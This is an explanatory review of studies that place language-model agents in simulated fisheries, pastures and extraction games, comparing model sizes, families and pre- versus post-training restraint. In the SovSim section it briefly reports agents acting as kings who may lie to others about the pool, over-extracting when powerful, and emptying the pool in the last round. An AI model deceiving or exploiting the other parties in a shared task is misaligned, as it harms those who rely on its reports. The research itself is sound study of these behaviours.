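# How base models and post-trained models differ in sustaining shared resources

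## What does it mean for a language model to sustain a shared resource?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers use such models to build agents, which are programs that act over many steps, and several agents can draw on the same limited resource. To study how agents behave in this situation, researchers place groups of them in simulated fisheries, pastures and rivers, and record whether the group leaves enough for the resource to recover or takes until nothing remains.

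The models in these tests differ in their training. Each begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Most then go through post-training, further stages that turn the model into an assistant. A model may gain or lose the restraint needed to sustain a shared lake at any point in this process. An agent that limits its catch might do so for any of three reasons, which look the same from its behavior: training has given it a lasting tendency to cooperate, it can work out what will happen to the fish, or the wording of the test pushes it to hold back.

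### How a language model acts in a simulation

A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. If x is the prompt and y the answer, made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as a policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that turns situations into actions. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. A fishery simulation works the same way on a coarser scale, where the situation is a page of text with the rules and the state of the lake, and the action is how many tons of fish to catch.

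A small program around the model writes a prompt that contains the rules, the amount of fish in the lake and some notes on earlier months. The model generates an answer. The program extracts the number from it, removes that many tons of fish from the lake, and writes the result into the next prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed, so anything an agent carries over from one month to the next has to be in the prompt.

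A good deal of later work builds on one such simulation, GovSim (short for Governance of the Commons Simulation), which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Its fishery prompt casts the model as John, one of five fishermen on a lake. Each fisherman earns $1,000 per ton of fish and aims to optimise long-run income. The prompt ends with a request to think step by step and to put the catch, from 0 to 100 tons, after the word "Answer". The same model also plays the other four fishermen, Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, under the same rules. This is called self-play.

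The five agents privately submit how much they want to catch, and the program carries out all the catches at once. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the program hands out the fish one ton at a time, at random, until none remain. A mayor then announces what everyone caught, the agents talk in a group chat, and each writes notes for the coming months. GovSim also has versions with sheep on a common pasture and factories that pollute a river, both of which use the same arithmetic.

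### The fishery and its arithmetic

Fisheries are a standard example of a common-pool resource: many people can draw on them, and they yield less to everyone when people take too much. In *Beyond Markets and States*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (2010) defines such resources by two properties: what one user takes is gone for the others, and it is hard to keep users out. A weather forecast has only the second property, since reading it leaves just as much for the next reader. Ostrom also reports that in laboratory experiments with people, isolated, anonymous users overharvest, and simply letting them talk reduces overharvesting. This pattern is relevant to all the later work with machines.

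The GovSim lake starts full, at 100 tons. After each month's fishing the remaining fish double, but never beyond 100. If the stock falls below 5 tons the lake collapses and nobody can catch anything again. A run lasts at most twelve months. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, which tests eight newer models on an extended version of the same fishery, puts the regrowth into one line. With S for the stock and C for the capacity of the lake,

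next month's S = min(C, 2 × max(0, S − total catch)).

How much can the group take without shrinking the lake? Piatti and colleagues call this amount the sustainability threshold. Write h(t) for the stock in month t and g for the growth factor. The threshold is then

f(t) = max{x : g(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)},

the largest total catch x after which the remaining fish grow back to at least the level they started from. Dividing the condition by g gives h(t) − x ≥ h(t)/g, so x can be at most h(t)(1 − 1/g). In the fishery g is 2 and the threshold is half the stock. For a full lake that means 50 tons, or 10 for each of the five fishers.

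Fishing at the threshold only keeps the stock at its current level. If the stock has dropped to 60 tons and the group keeps taking the permitted 30, it will find 60 again every month. To refill the lake by the next month, the five of them could take no more than 10 tons in total.

A small increase can make a sustainable catch unsustainable. The table follows one group whose members each ask for 10 tons every month and another whose members each ask for 11.

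| Month | Stock, 10 tons each | Total catch | Stock, 11 tons each | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 55 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 90 | 55 |
| 3 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 55 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 to 12 | 100 | 50 a month | 0 | 0 |
| Whole year | | 600 | | 195 |

If each fisher takes one extra ton a month, the group's yearly catch falls by about two thirds, from 120 tons each to 39. But at the start of month two the lake is still nine tenths full, so an agent that looks only at the current stock has little cause for alarm. The stock then falls from 90 tons to 70 to 30, because the group takes the same catch from a smaller stock each month, leaving fewer fish to double.

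Piatti and colleagues score runs in several ways. Survival time is the number of months that begin with more than 5 tons in the lake, so the 11-ton group scores 4 and a group that empties the lake at once scores 1. Survival rate is the share of runs that last all twelve months. They ran each model five times in each of the three settings, so one run changes a model's overall survival rate by almost seven percentage points. Small differences in survival rate between models therefore deserve little weight.

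Efficiency is the total catch as a percentage of the most that the group could take while keeping the lake full, 12 × 50 = 600 tons, capped at 100%. The 11-ton group reaches 32.5%, and a group that takes all 100 tons in the first month gets 16.7%. Five fishers who take only 5 tons each per month keep fish in the lake all year but score 50%, and a group that never fished would have a perfect survival rate and an efficiency of zero. Survival alone therefore cannot distinguish good management from excessive caution. Piatti and colleagues saw such caution in agents running on GPT-4-turbo, which argued for limits below the sustainable one.

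Two further measures use individual agents' catches. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' total catches, so equal catches score 1. Over-usage is the share of individual catches above the sustainable level. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) sets that level, in its rebuilt version of the fishery, at half the stock divided by the number of agents, rounded down.

### Why restraint means different things in different games

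GovSim is a renewable commons, meaning that its stock carries over between rounds, regrows, and can collapse. An agent there can have a purely selfish reason to hold back. Suppose four fishers ask for 10 tons every month whatever happens, and a fifth asks for 11. The lake starts the first six months with 100, 98, 94, 86, 70, and 38 tons, and is emptied in the sixth. By then the fifth fisher has caught about 63 tons. If he had also asked for 10, he would have caught 120 by the end of the year. Taking 60 tons in the first month would empty the lake immediately and leave him with only those 60.

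The argument weakens near the end, because a selfish fisher who knew which month was last would have no future lake to protect and would take everything he could. GovSim's rules refer to "many months" without giving an end date, so he still has a long-run reason to conserve. The survival measure also would not detect overfishing in the final month, since a lake that is full at the start of month twelve already counts as having survived.

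The selfish case for restraint also weakens when a fisher cannot rely on the others. If four fishers each ask for 50 tons, the lake will be empty by evening, and the fifth loses by asking for only 10. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained simple learning programs, not language models, on the fishery and rewarded each program only for its own catch. Given a full lake, the trained programs asked for about 48 tons each on average and emptied it in the first month, getting 20 tons apiece. Under the best policy for everyone to follow at once, each would have taken 10 tons a month and 120 over the year. Half of all moves during training were random, so the programs probably learned in a world where the lake seldom lasted. Still, the result qualifies the claim that selfish foresight is enough, because a fisher also needs some expectation that the others will hold back.

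Herr, Gardner and Walker (1995), in *Appropriation Externalities in the Commons*, studied a version of this problem for human users of groundwater, where each user's pumping raises the cost of pumping for all. They separated costs that last only for the current round from costs that carry over into later ones. With two users, ten rounds and carry-over costs, the pair would do best if each pumped 6 units per round. Theory predicted that users who plan ahead in their own interest would instead each pump almost 34 units in the first round, about 16 in the second, and nothing by the seventh, because each hurries to pump the cheap water before the other does. The groundwater in their study does not regrow, so restraint brings less benefit than in a lake where the fish double, but the same race could happen in either.

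In a stationary resource game, extraction in one round does not affect the resource in the next. Every round offers the same choices, and payoffs depend only on that round's extraction. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses such a game, in which three players choose between low and high extraction and each unit earns less as the group's total rises. In one setting, each player earns 3.30 points if all three choose low extraction and 2.70 if all three choose high. A player who alone chooses high extraction earns 4.20. High extraction earns a player more in that round whatever the other two choose.

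When the game is repeated, a player again has a reason to hold back, because its partners may respond by taking more themselves. In the same setting, a player who takes more gains 0.90 points once. If the other two then take more in every later round, that player is 0.60 points worse off in each of those rounds than under mutual restraint. Liu and colleagues let copies of a model play for 200 rounds and state in the prompt that another round will follow with 99% probability, so the threat of retaliation carries some weight. But if its partners never change their behaviour, an agent that cares only about its own points should always take more.

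The usual measure in the stationary game is the restraint rate, the share of decisions in which an agent takes the lower extraction option. It may not measure the same quality as GovSim's survival rate. A model that isn't greedy may still deplete the lake in GovSim's fishery because it cannot do the arithmetic, while the stationary game may reward a model that does the arithmetic well for taking more. The same model could therefore look cooperative in the fishery and selfish in the stationary game.

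### Base models and the stages of post-training

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. That collection includes textbooks, writing by and about fishermen and economists, and arguments about overfishing. The model has not yet been trained to answer questions or to take a particular side in them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses, written by people or stronger models, and train the model to make those responses more likely. Zhao and colleagues call this off-policy learning, because the model learns from text it did not produce. An SFT checkpoint is a saved copy of the model after this stage.

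Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two answers is better, and a second model learns to predict those judgements as a score. The language model then trains on its own new answers to raise their score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually from a fixed collection.

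In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program judges the model's work instead of a human. The model attempts a mathematics or coding problem many times, the program checks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Many reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer, get much of their skill from this stage. A model can improve a great deal at this stage without seeing any examples about fairness or sharing.

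These recipes aim mostly at following instructions, safety and correct answers, so any effect on how a model treats a shared lake is probably a by-product. The clearest way to look for such an effect is to compare models within a lineage, meaning a base model and the post-trained checkpoints derived from it. Liu and colleagues do this for seven lineages, each with three checkpoints called Base, SFT and Aligned. "Aligned" refers to the later stage of preference or reward optimisation and does not imply that the model behaves well. The method used at that stage is DPO in four lineages, RLHF in two, and reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics in one.

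A base model given GovSim's question may well continue with a second question or a story about John, so the prompt has to look like a document whose next part is a decision. Liu and colleagues have every checkpoint, including base models, write a rationale and then select one of the labels for the legal actions. This produces a recorded move in every round, though the model may not understand the game.

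GovSim requires much more of an agent, which has to state an amount, take part in a conversation and keep useful notes every month. Piatti and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. The evidence on sustaining a shared resource therefore comes mainly from post-trained models, while base models have been tested directly mainly in games that have no resource to deplete.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

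One explanation for restraint is a prosocial disposition, a tendency to benefit the group that persists across games, wordings and partners. If post-training creates this disposition, restraint should rise from the base model to later checkpoints in the same lineage, even in the stationary game, where restraint lowers the agent's payoff in every round. Changing the story around the decision but not the payoffs should have little effect. The hypothesis makes all of these predictions, so a good result in one fishery supports it only weakly.

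Restraint may instead come from working out the consequences. In an example from *Theory of Scene* (2026), five agents face a full GovSim lake. Each notes that they all have the same role and compete for the same fish, then asks for 10 tons in the first month, though none of them had proposed that figure. On this account, the models that calculate best should sustain the lake longest, whatever their training stage. In a stationary game, the same skill could also lead to higher extraction, at least where partners are unlikely to retaliate.

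Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate test problems. Scores on working out the sustainable catch, including a guess at what the others would do, accounted for about 82% of the variation in survival time between models (R² = 0.82). But this correlation across finished models doesn't isolate the effect of calculation. Models that calculate better also tend to be larger, and they have often been more heavily post-trained.

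The third candidate is the wording of the prompt. If restraint depends on wording, then changing the role, changing the story or adding one sentence should shift the results about as much as changing the model does, even if the payoffs stay the same. Wording does affect other decisions by language models. Rehm's agents could vote on laws that expelled members from the fishery, and one sentence of framing raised their approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured attitudes to risk in twelve models and found that these varied across prompts. It also found that fine-tuning could set a chosen attitude to risk, so sensitivity to wording does not rule out an effect of training.

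Even a prompt meant to be neutral can contain details that might affect a model's behavior. Piatti and colleagues wrote GovSim's instructions to prime neither cooperation nor greed, but the rules include a worked example of moderate fishing, in which five fishermen take 30 out of 90 tons and the lake recovers completely.

Changing the prompt can also give the model new information. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory saying, in effect, that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Average survival time rose by about four months. The added sentence gives the agents the sustainable limit, so a model that had failed to calculate it would improve for that reason alone. If the reasoning account is right, the same hint should do little for a model that had already calculated the limit.

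Changing what models are told about the future raises a similar problem. Liu and colleagues showed models the same past rounds of their stationary game and varied only the instructions about what comes next. Restraint averaged about 44% when models were told the current round was the last, and 59% when they were told there was a 99% chance of another. An agent that reasons about its partners should also show less restraint in a last round, because its partners can no longer respond. A change of prompt can count as evidence for the wording account only if it leaves the payoffs, the time horizon and the available information unchanged.

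## Do larger models and newer model families do better?

In the first broad comparison of models in a renewable commons, a few large, expensive models sometimes sustained the resource for a year, and small ones never did. In later tests, however, some small models succeeded, and some newer and more capable ones used up the resource within a few rounds when the rules or the instructions changed.

### The 2024 benchmark

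Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models in GovSim in 2024, running each one fifteen times in total across the three settings. They set the temperature to zero, so the program always took the most probable next token. The table gives the scores of the models most relevant to the question of size.

| Model (2024 scores) | Runs lasting 12 months | Survival rate | Mean survival time in months |
|---|---|---|---|
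| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 of 15 | 40.0% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Qwen-72B | 0 of 15 | 0% | 1.8 |
| Claude-3 Sonnet | 0 of 15 | 0% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0 of 15 | 0% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 of 15 | 0% | 1.0 |

GPT-4o leads GPT-4-turbo by two runs, which is too few to rank the top three. The gap between those three and the models at zero is much harder to attribute to chance. Models also did better in the fishery than in the other two settings. Piatti and colleagues suggest this is because a fisher has to think only about fish, while a shepherd has to work out how sheep affect grass.

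One study concluded that only the largest and most powerful models ever reach a sustainable outcome. Comparisons within model families only partly support this. Opus, the top model of the Claude-3 family, survived seven times, while Sonnet and the smaller Haiku never did. Qwen went from no surviving runs at 72 billion parameters to three at 110 billion. But Llama-3-70B survived no longer than Llama-3-8B, despite having almost nine times as many parameters, and both emptied the resource in the first month of every run. The larger model's agents did share the catch more evenly, with an equality score of 91% against 57%.

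It is also hard to check whether the top three models are the largest, because all three are closed and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their sizes. Among OpenAI's models, the number of surviving runs rose from one with GPT-4 to six with GPT-4-turbo and eight with GPT-4o. Better training could explain that rise as easily as more parameters could.

The benchmark also doesn't score any base models, so it cannot show how post-training affects performance. Llama-3-70B scored zero, but its base model might have managed a lake better, worse or equally badly.

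### Do the results hold up?

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery part of the experiment with eight of the original models, running each three times. The same models passed and failed as before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o sustained the fishery for all twelve months in every run, but it collapsed after two months with both Llama-3 models.

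GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o tied on survival but not on efficiency. GPT-4-turbo's fishers caught 120 tons each over the year, the most that a full lake allows. GPT-4o's caught about 71 tons each, so they kept the lake healthy partly by leaving many fish they could have safely caught.

Curvo and colleagues then added four models that the 2024 study had not included. DeepSeek-V3 lasted the full year in every run. GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, lasted little more than a month. This fits the claim that larger models do better, but DeepSeek-V3's size depends on which parameters are counted. It has 671 billion in total, almost ten times as many as Llama-3-70B, but uses only 37 billion at a time, about half as many as Llama-3-70B.

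The same team rewrote the fishery as a shared house where trash piles up and residents have to give something up to remove it, keeping the arithmetic the same. In this version Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B all lasted twelve months in every run. Only Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B had trouble. The agents often talked about taking turns, which they never did in the fishery version. Most of the gap between large and small models disappeared when the story changed, so the fishery scores cannot measure only how well each model handles a regrowing stock.

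Curvo and colleagues also mixed models in one fishery and found that a model's success with copies of itself did not reliably predict its success with other models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the fishery all year in every run. Four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted 3.7 months on average, although groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo agents always lasted the full year.

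One month of overfishing is hard to repair, and agents cannot talk before the first harvest. In one run, a GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons in the first month, then promised to take 10 from then on after a DeepSeek-V3 agent objected. Suppose the other four had taken 10 each. The lake would fall from 100 tons to 40 and regrow to 80. If all five then kept to 10 tons, the stock would start month three at 60 tons and month four at 20, and the lake would be empty by the end of month four. To hold it at 80, they would have to cut their catches to 8 tons each. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents sometimes fished below their usual level to make up for a partner's excess. With two GPT-4o-mini agents among the five, one run lasted the year and two collapsed, after three and four months. With three, the lake collapsed after the first month.

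Silverio et al. (2026) present the clearest challenge to the claim about size in *Reproducibility Study*, where they ran GovSim with recent small open models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached a sustainable equilibrium with a fifth as many parameters as Llama-3-70B. DeepSeek made it by distillation, fine-tuning a Qwen model on reasoning text generated by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Silverio et al. attribute the narrower gap between small and large models to advances in model design and instruction tuning. In another replication, van Erven et al. (2025) found that newer models did better than older ones when the prompt left the limits implicit.

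One success of this kind shows that a model doesn't have to be among the largest to sustain the resource. Size may still help, since a larger model with the same training might do better.

### Newer models under different instructions

In GovSim's standard game, agents aim to earn a good long-run income. A user could also tell an agent to exploit the group or serve it, and newer models appear to respond more strongly to either instruction.

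*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared three recent models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) with DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote strategies for a whole game instead of choosing a move each round. It wrote some under an instruction to be "collective" and others under an instruction to be "exploitative", and the researchers had them coded as small programs. For most models they collected 512 strategies per instruction. The programs take little compute to run, so groups could have up to 256 players, but the players could not talk.

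One of the games is a renewable commons that lasts 20 rounds. Each player chooses restrained or intensive extraction, and intensive extraction takes twice as much. Let s be the stock as a fraction of its maximum and c the fraction of players who choose restraint. After extraction, cs/2 remains, and the regrowth rule then gives

next round's s = 1.5cs − 0.5c²s².

If everyone holds back, c is 1 and a full stock stays full. Each player earns 2 points a round, or 40 over the game. If everyone extracts intensively in the first round, each earns 4 points and nothing grows back. In between, the stock holds steady at s = (3c − 2)/c², which is above zero only if c is more than two thirds. If a third of the players always extract intensively, they will run down the stock even if everyone else holds back.

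Groups of the three recent models earned close to the minimum unless most of their strategies came from the collective instruction. Without such a majority, groups of the older models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, earned more. But when every strategy came from the collective instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the recent models, was the only model to earn the maximum at all four group sizes, from 4 to 256 players.

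Willis and colleagues also measured how far apart each model's collective and exploitative strategies were, relative to the variation within each set. In the commons game the figure was 0.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.2 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.1 for Mistral 7B. Mistral wrote much the same strategies whether it was asked for collective or exploitative ones. Its better results in exploitative groups may therefore come from poor instruction-following, so they are weak evidence that older models are more cooperative. Another flaw in the comparison is that Llama and Mistral often failed to produce working code. The researchers kept only the strategies that ran, which probably favoured simple ones.

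DeepSeek R1 does not fit neatly into a division between older and newer models. In a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that grows and is then shared equally, its groups earned well even when all their strategies came from an instruction to be exploitative, while Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative groups earned the minimum.

The researchers then simulated people choosing agents by results. They started with 512 users, spread evenly over the models and instructions. After each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their choices and the rest mostly copied users who had earned more. In the commons game with groups of four, a collective instruction won in all 100 simulations, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model in 91. In groups of 64, an exploitative instruction won every time, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model in 98. The groups of four captured 73% of the possible gain from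 cooperation, compared with 5% for the groups of 64. The same set of models produced both results, so a model's score in a group of four or five may not carry over to a larger population.

### Adding a boss or a king

In GovSim, all agents have equal rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) introduces SovSim, a simulation in which one agent can have more power than the others. Four copies of a model share a pool worth $120 for twelve rounds. Each can take up to $30 per round, and whatever remains doubles, up to $120. In one version, a boss moves last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same $30 limit. In another, a king also moves last and can take everything left. In the harshest version, the king first tells the others the size of the pool, and may lie.

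Borah ran each of eleven models five times per version at temperature zero. These are the survival rates, published in May 2026.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
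| Mistral-Large-3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When agents have equal power in SovSim, ten of the eleven models score perfectly, including GPT-4o-mini, which emptied GovSim's lake in the first month. SovSim is a gentler test than GovSim, so these scores alone don't show progress since 2024. An agent's payoff in each SovSim round is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore adds 1 point and subtracts 0.75, a net gain of only 0.25 points. In GovSim, agents earn nothing that month from fish they leave in the lake.

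SovSim's prompt also includes the number of rounds remaining, and some agents seem to have used it. Groups running on Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash each earned exactly 920 points in the equal-power version. If all four agents take $15 in a round, the pool stays full and the group earns 80 points. If they each take $30, they empty the pool and the group earns 40. Eleven rounds at $15 and one at $30 add up to 920 points. Agents in these groups took more than their sustainable share in 8.3% of decisions, which matches one round in twelve. They seem to have conserved the pool until the last round, then emptied it because there were no later rounds to save it for.

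GPT-4o's kings followed a similar pattern, taking around $15 a round until round eleven and about $75 in the last. In their written reasoning, they explained that they took more because there were no future rounds. Borah's survival measure counts these runs as full successes.

Newer and larger models did not consistently do better with a king. GPT-5 is newer than GPT-4o, but its kings exhausted the pool after 3.8 rounds on average, while GPT-4o's pools lasted the whole game. Under a boss, Gemma-3-27B survived every run, while the much larger Llama-3.3-70B survived two in five. Within OpenAI's GPT-4o family, however, the larger model did far better than GPT-4o-mini.

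GPT-4o-mini gave acceptable answers to all 50 test questions about how much could sustainably be taken, but as king it took 96% of what the others had left. The word "king" did not seem to cause this. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral letters, all of GPT-4o-mini's runs still collapsed and all of GPT-4o's still survived.

At temperature zero, several models produced the same result in all five runs, so their scores amount to little more than one observation each. Borah repeated the equal-power and king versions at higher temperatures for two models. GPT-4o's survival with a king dropped to 80%, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at zero throughout.

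### Scores from the second half of 2026

More recent tests mostly use the cheaper models in each family. In one setting of Rehm's fishery, published in September 2026, with extended thinking on, runs lasted an average of 10.8 rounds with Sonnet 4.5 and 7.8 with the smaller Haiku 4.5. They lasted an average of 10.2 rounds with GPT-5.4 Mini and 7.6 with the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. The larger model's runs lasted longer in both pairs, as one would expect if size helps, but the margin of error for Nano alone is 4.4 rounds. In another setting, all Mini and Nano runs lasted exactly seven rounds.

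*Draining the Energy Commons* (July 2026) gave four agents a shared energy reserve that refills if they use it moderately. Each agent aimed to keep its own electricity on, and none was told to protect the reserve. The study tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, and describes the outcome as self-defeating overuse caused by a failure to coordinate. The basic problem therefore still occurred in newer models as of mid-2026.

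*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026) shows how much model families can differ and how misleading a high cooperation score can be, although its game has no shared stock. Players pay into a common fund, and if the fund misses its target, a catastrophe follows with probability p. The study varied p from 0 to 1 and calculated how much of the best possible payoff each model's groups lost.

| Model (October 2026) | Players paying exactly an equal share | Share of best payoff lost |
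|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 99.7% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2% | 80% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has the best average, but its agents paid their equal share at almost every opportunity, whatever the risk. This was close to ideal when a catastrophe was likely. When a catastrophe was impossible (p = 0), they still paid and lost half of what they could have earned, while GPT-5.6 Luna's agents lost nothing. A good score in the high-risk version alone therefore doesn't show that Gemini judged the danger well, because a fixed habit of paying an equal share would produce the same score. The table doesn't support a ranking by size either. Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, lost more than twice as much as Flash-Lite, which Google sells as a light model.

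### Separating size from training

When Llama-3-70B empties a lake and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B preserves one, several differences besides their number of parameters could explain the result. The models learned from different text, they date from different years, and one of them had extra training on long written reasoning. Every comparison between families has this problem, and adding more families does not solve it if newer models consistently have both better data and heavier post-training.

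Comparisons within a family come closer to isolating the effect of size, because developers tend to use similar data and methods for models released together. In these tests, the larger model usually did at least as well as the smaller one. But developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, so the two can also differ in post-training.

Scores at the top or bottom of the scale can also hide differences between models. The two Llama-3 models both scored zero in GovSim, which might mean that size made no difference, or that both fell short by different amounts. In Curvo and colleagues' fishery, both models lasted the full year once the prompt stated the sustainable limit. In Borah's equal-power game, ten models tied at 100% but behaved very differently under a king.

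These scores can help someone choose between two post-trained models for a task that resembles the test, but they can't show what post-training did, because none of them come from base models. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's success might come from the reasoning text that DeepSeek trained it on, or from abilities that its base model, Qwen2.5-14B, already had. To find out, researchers would have to test Qwen2.5-14B in the same fishery with the same prompts.

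## What happens when the same model is tested before and after post-training?

In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues compared the same models before and after post-training, which the fishery studies did not do. The models played 200 rounds of self-play in a stationary resource game. When they could see up to 40 past rounds, the base models chose low extraction in about 65% of decisions on average, compared with 31% for the SFT checkpoints and 23% for the Aligned checkpoints. The size of the drop varied greatly across the seven lineages.

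### Seven models at three stages

The seven models have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and anyone can download their weights. In some lineages, one organisation did all the training. In others, a second organisation post-trained the base model: Hugging Face turned Mistral-7B into Zephyr, the Allen Institute for AI turned Llama-3.1-8B into Tülu 3, and Nvidia turned Qwen3-8B into Nemotron-Cascade.

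Identifying the base model that a checkpoint was trained from takes some care. InternLM2 has two pretrained versions with 7 billion parameters, one of which had additional pretraining. Liu and colleagues used the other because the SFT checkpoint's documentation names it as the starting point. The match is looser for SmolLM2. They tested the published base model, but the SFT checkpoint started from a version with a context of about 8,000 tokens.

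The prompt contains the rules, the 99% chance of another round, and an instruction to earn as many points as possible in the long run. It also includes the results of recent rounds, up to a history limit of either 2 or 40. Liu and colleagues ran every payoff setting five times, for a total of 48,000 decisions per checkpoint at each history limit in the resource game.

### What the players stand to gain

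Three players each choose an extraction x, which is either 1 (restrained) or a higher amount h. Player i earns

uᵢ = xᵢ(V − Σxⱼ), with V = 3h + 1 + 2θ.

Σxⱼ is the total all three players extract. The bracket is the value of each extracted unit, which falls by one point for every unit anyone takes. The earlier payoffs use h = 1.5 and θ = 0.4, where V is 6.3. Each of three restrained players earns 1 × (6.3 − 3) = 3.30, each of three high extractors earns 1.5 × (6.3 − 4.5) = 2.70, and a lone high extractor earns 1.5 × (6.3 − 3.5) = 4.20. The table adds the remaining cases.

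| Own extraction | Neither other player restrained | One restrained | Both restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.80 | 3.30 |
| 1.5 | 2.70 | 3.45 | 4.20 |

The bottom row is higher in every column, and the same is true for any h and θ in the study. If the other two players together take Y, switching from 1 to h adds

(h − 1)(2h + 2θ − Y)

points. Y can be at most 2h, so the gain is never less than 2θ(h − 1), which is positive. At the same time, each of three restrained players earns 2(h − 1)(1 − θ) more than each of three high extractors. As θ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, taking more becomes more tempting, and the benefit of mutual restraint shrinks to a quarter of its size. Liu and colleagues combined four values of θ (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) with four values of h (1.25, 1.5, 2.5 and 3), making 16 settings.

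A selfish player who looks ahead could still hold back in all 16 games, so the payoffs don't make low restraint unavoidable. The hardest setting for restraint has h = 3 and θ = 0.8. A player who stops holding back there gains 11.20 points once, but if the others respond by permanently taking more, everyone then earns 0.80 points less per round than under mutual restraint. With a 99% chance of continuing after each round, the game lasts 99 further rounds on average, so the player would lose about 79 points over those rounds.

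However, a restraint rate of 100% does not always give the group its highest income. The three players' total income is X(V − X), where X is their total extraction. In the example above, the group earns 9.90 points if nobody takes more, 9.80 if one player does, 9.20 if two do and 8.10 if all three do. With h = 3 and θ = 0.4, these totals become 23.40, 29.00, 26.60 and 16.20, so the players would earn most by taking turns as the one high extractor. The same is true whenever h + θ is more than 2, which covers 11 of the 16 settings. In every setting, the group earns least if all three take more, so a very low restraint rate does reduce its income. Liu and colleagues do not convert restraint into group earnings for this game.

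### Restraint before and after post-training

Across the four values of θ, average restraint at a history limit of 40 is between 62% and 68% for the base models, between 27% and 33% for the SFT checkpoints, and between 20% and 26% for the Aligned checkpoints. The lineages behind these averages differ greatly. Each figure in the table is a mean over all 16 payoff settings.

| Lineage | Base | SFT | Aligned | Method of the last stage |
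|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 (1.7B) | over 99% | 14% | 10% | DPO |
| DeepSeekMath (7B) | 91% | 59% | 22% | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 84% | 33% | 30% | DPO |
| Zephyr (7B) | 63% | 35% | 31% | DPO |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 48% | 13% | 9% | DPO |
| InternLM2 (7B) | 44% | 26% | 38% | RLHF |
| Nemotron-Cascade (8B) | 26% | 36% | 23% | RLHF |

SmolLM2 had the largest drop in low extraction after post-training. Its base model almost always chose low extraction, while its post-trained checkpoints did so less than 20% of the time at every value of θ. InternLM2 had a much smaller drop, with its Aligned checkpoint only 5 to 9 points below its base model.

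Nemotron-Cascade is an exception, because its SFT checkpoint was more restrained than its base model. The difference was 24 points at θ = 0.2 and between 4 and 7 points at the other values of θ. Repeated runs of this lineage varied so much that the smaller differences could easily be noise. The Aligned checkpoint was about as restrained as the base model.

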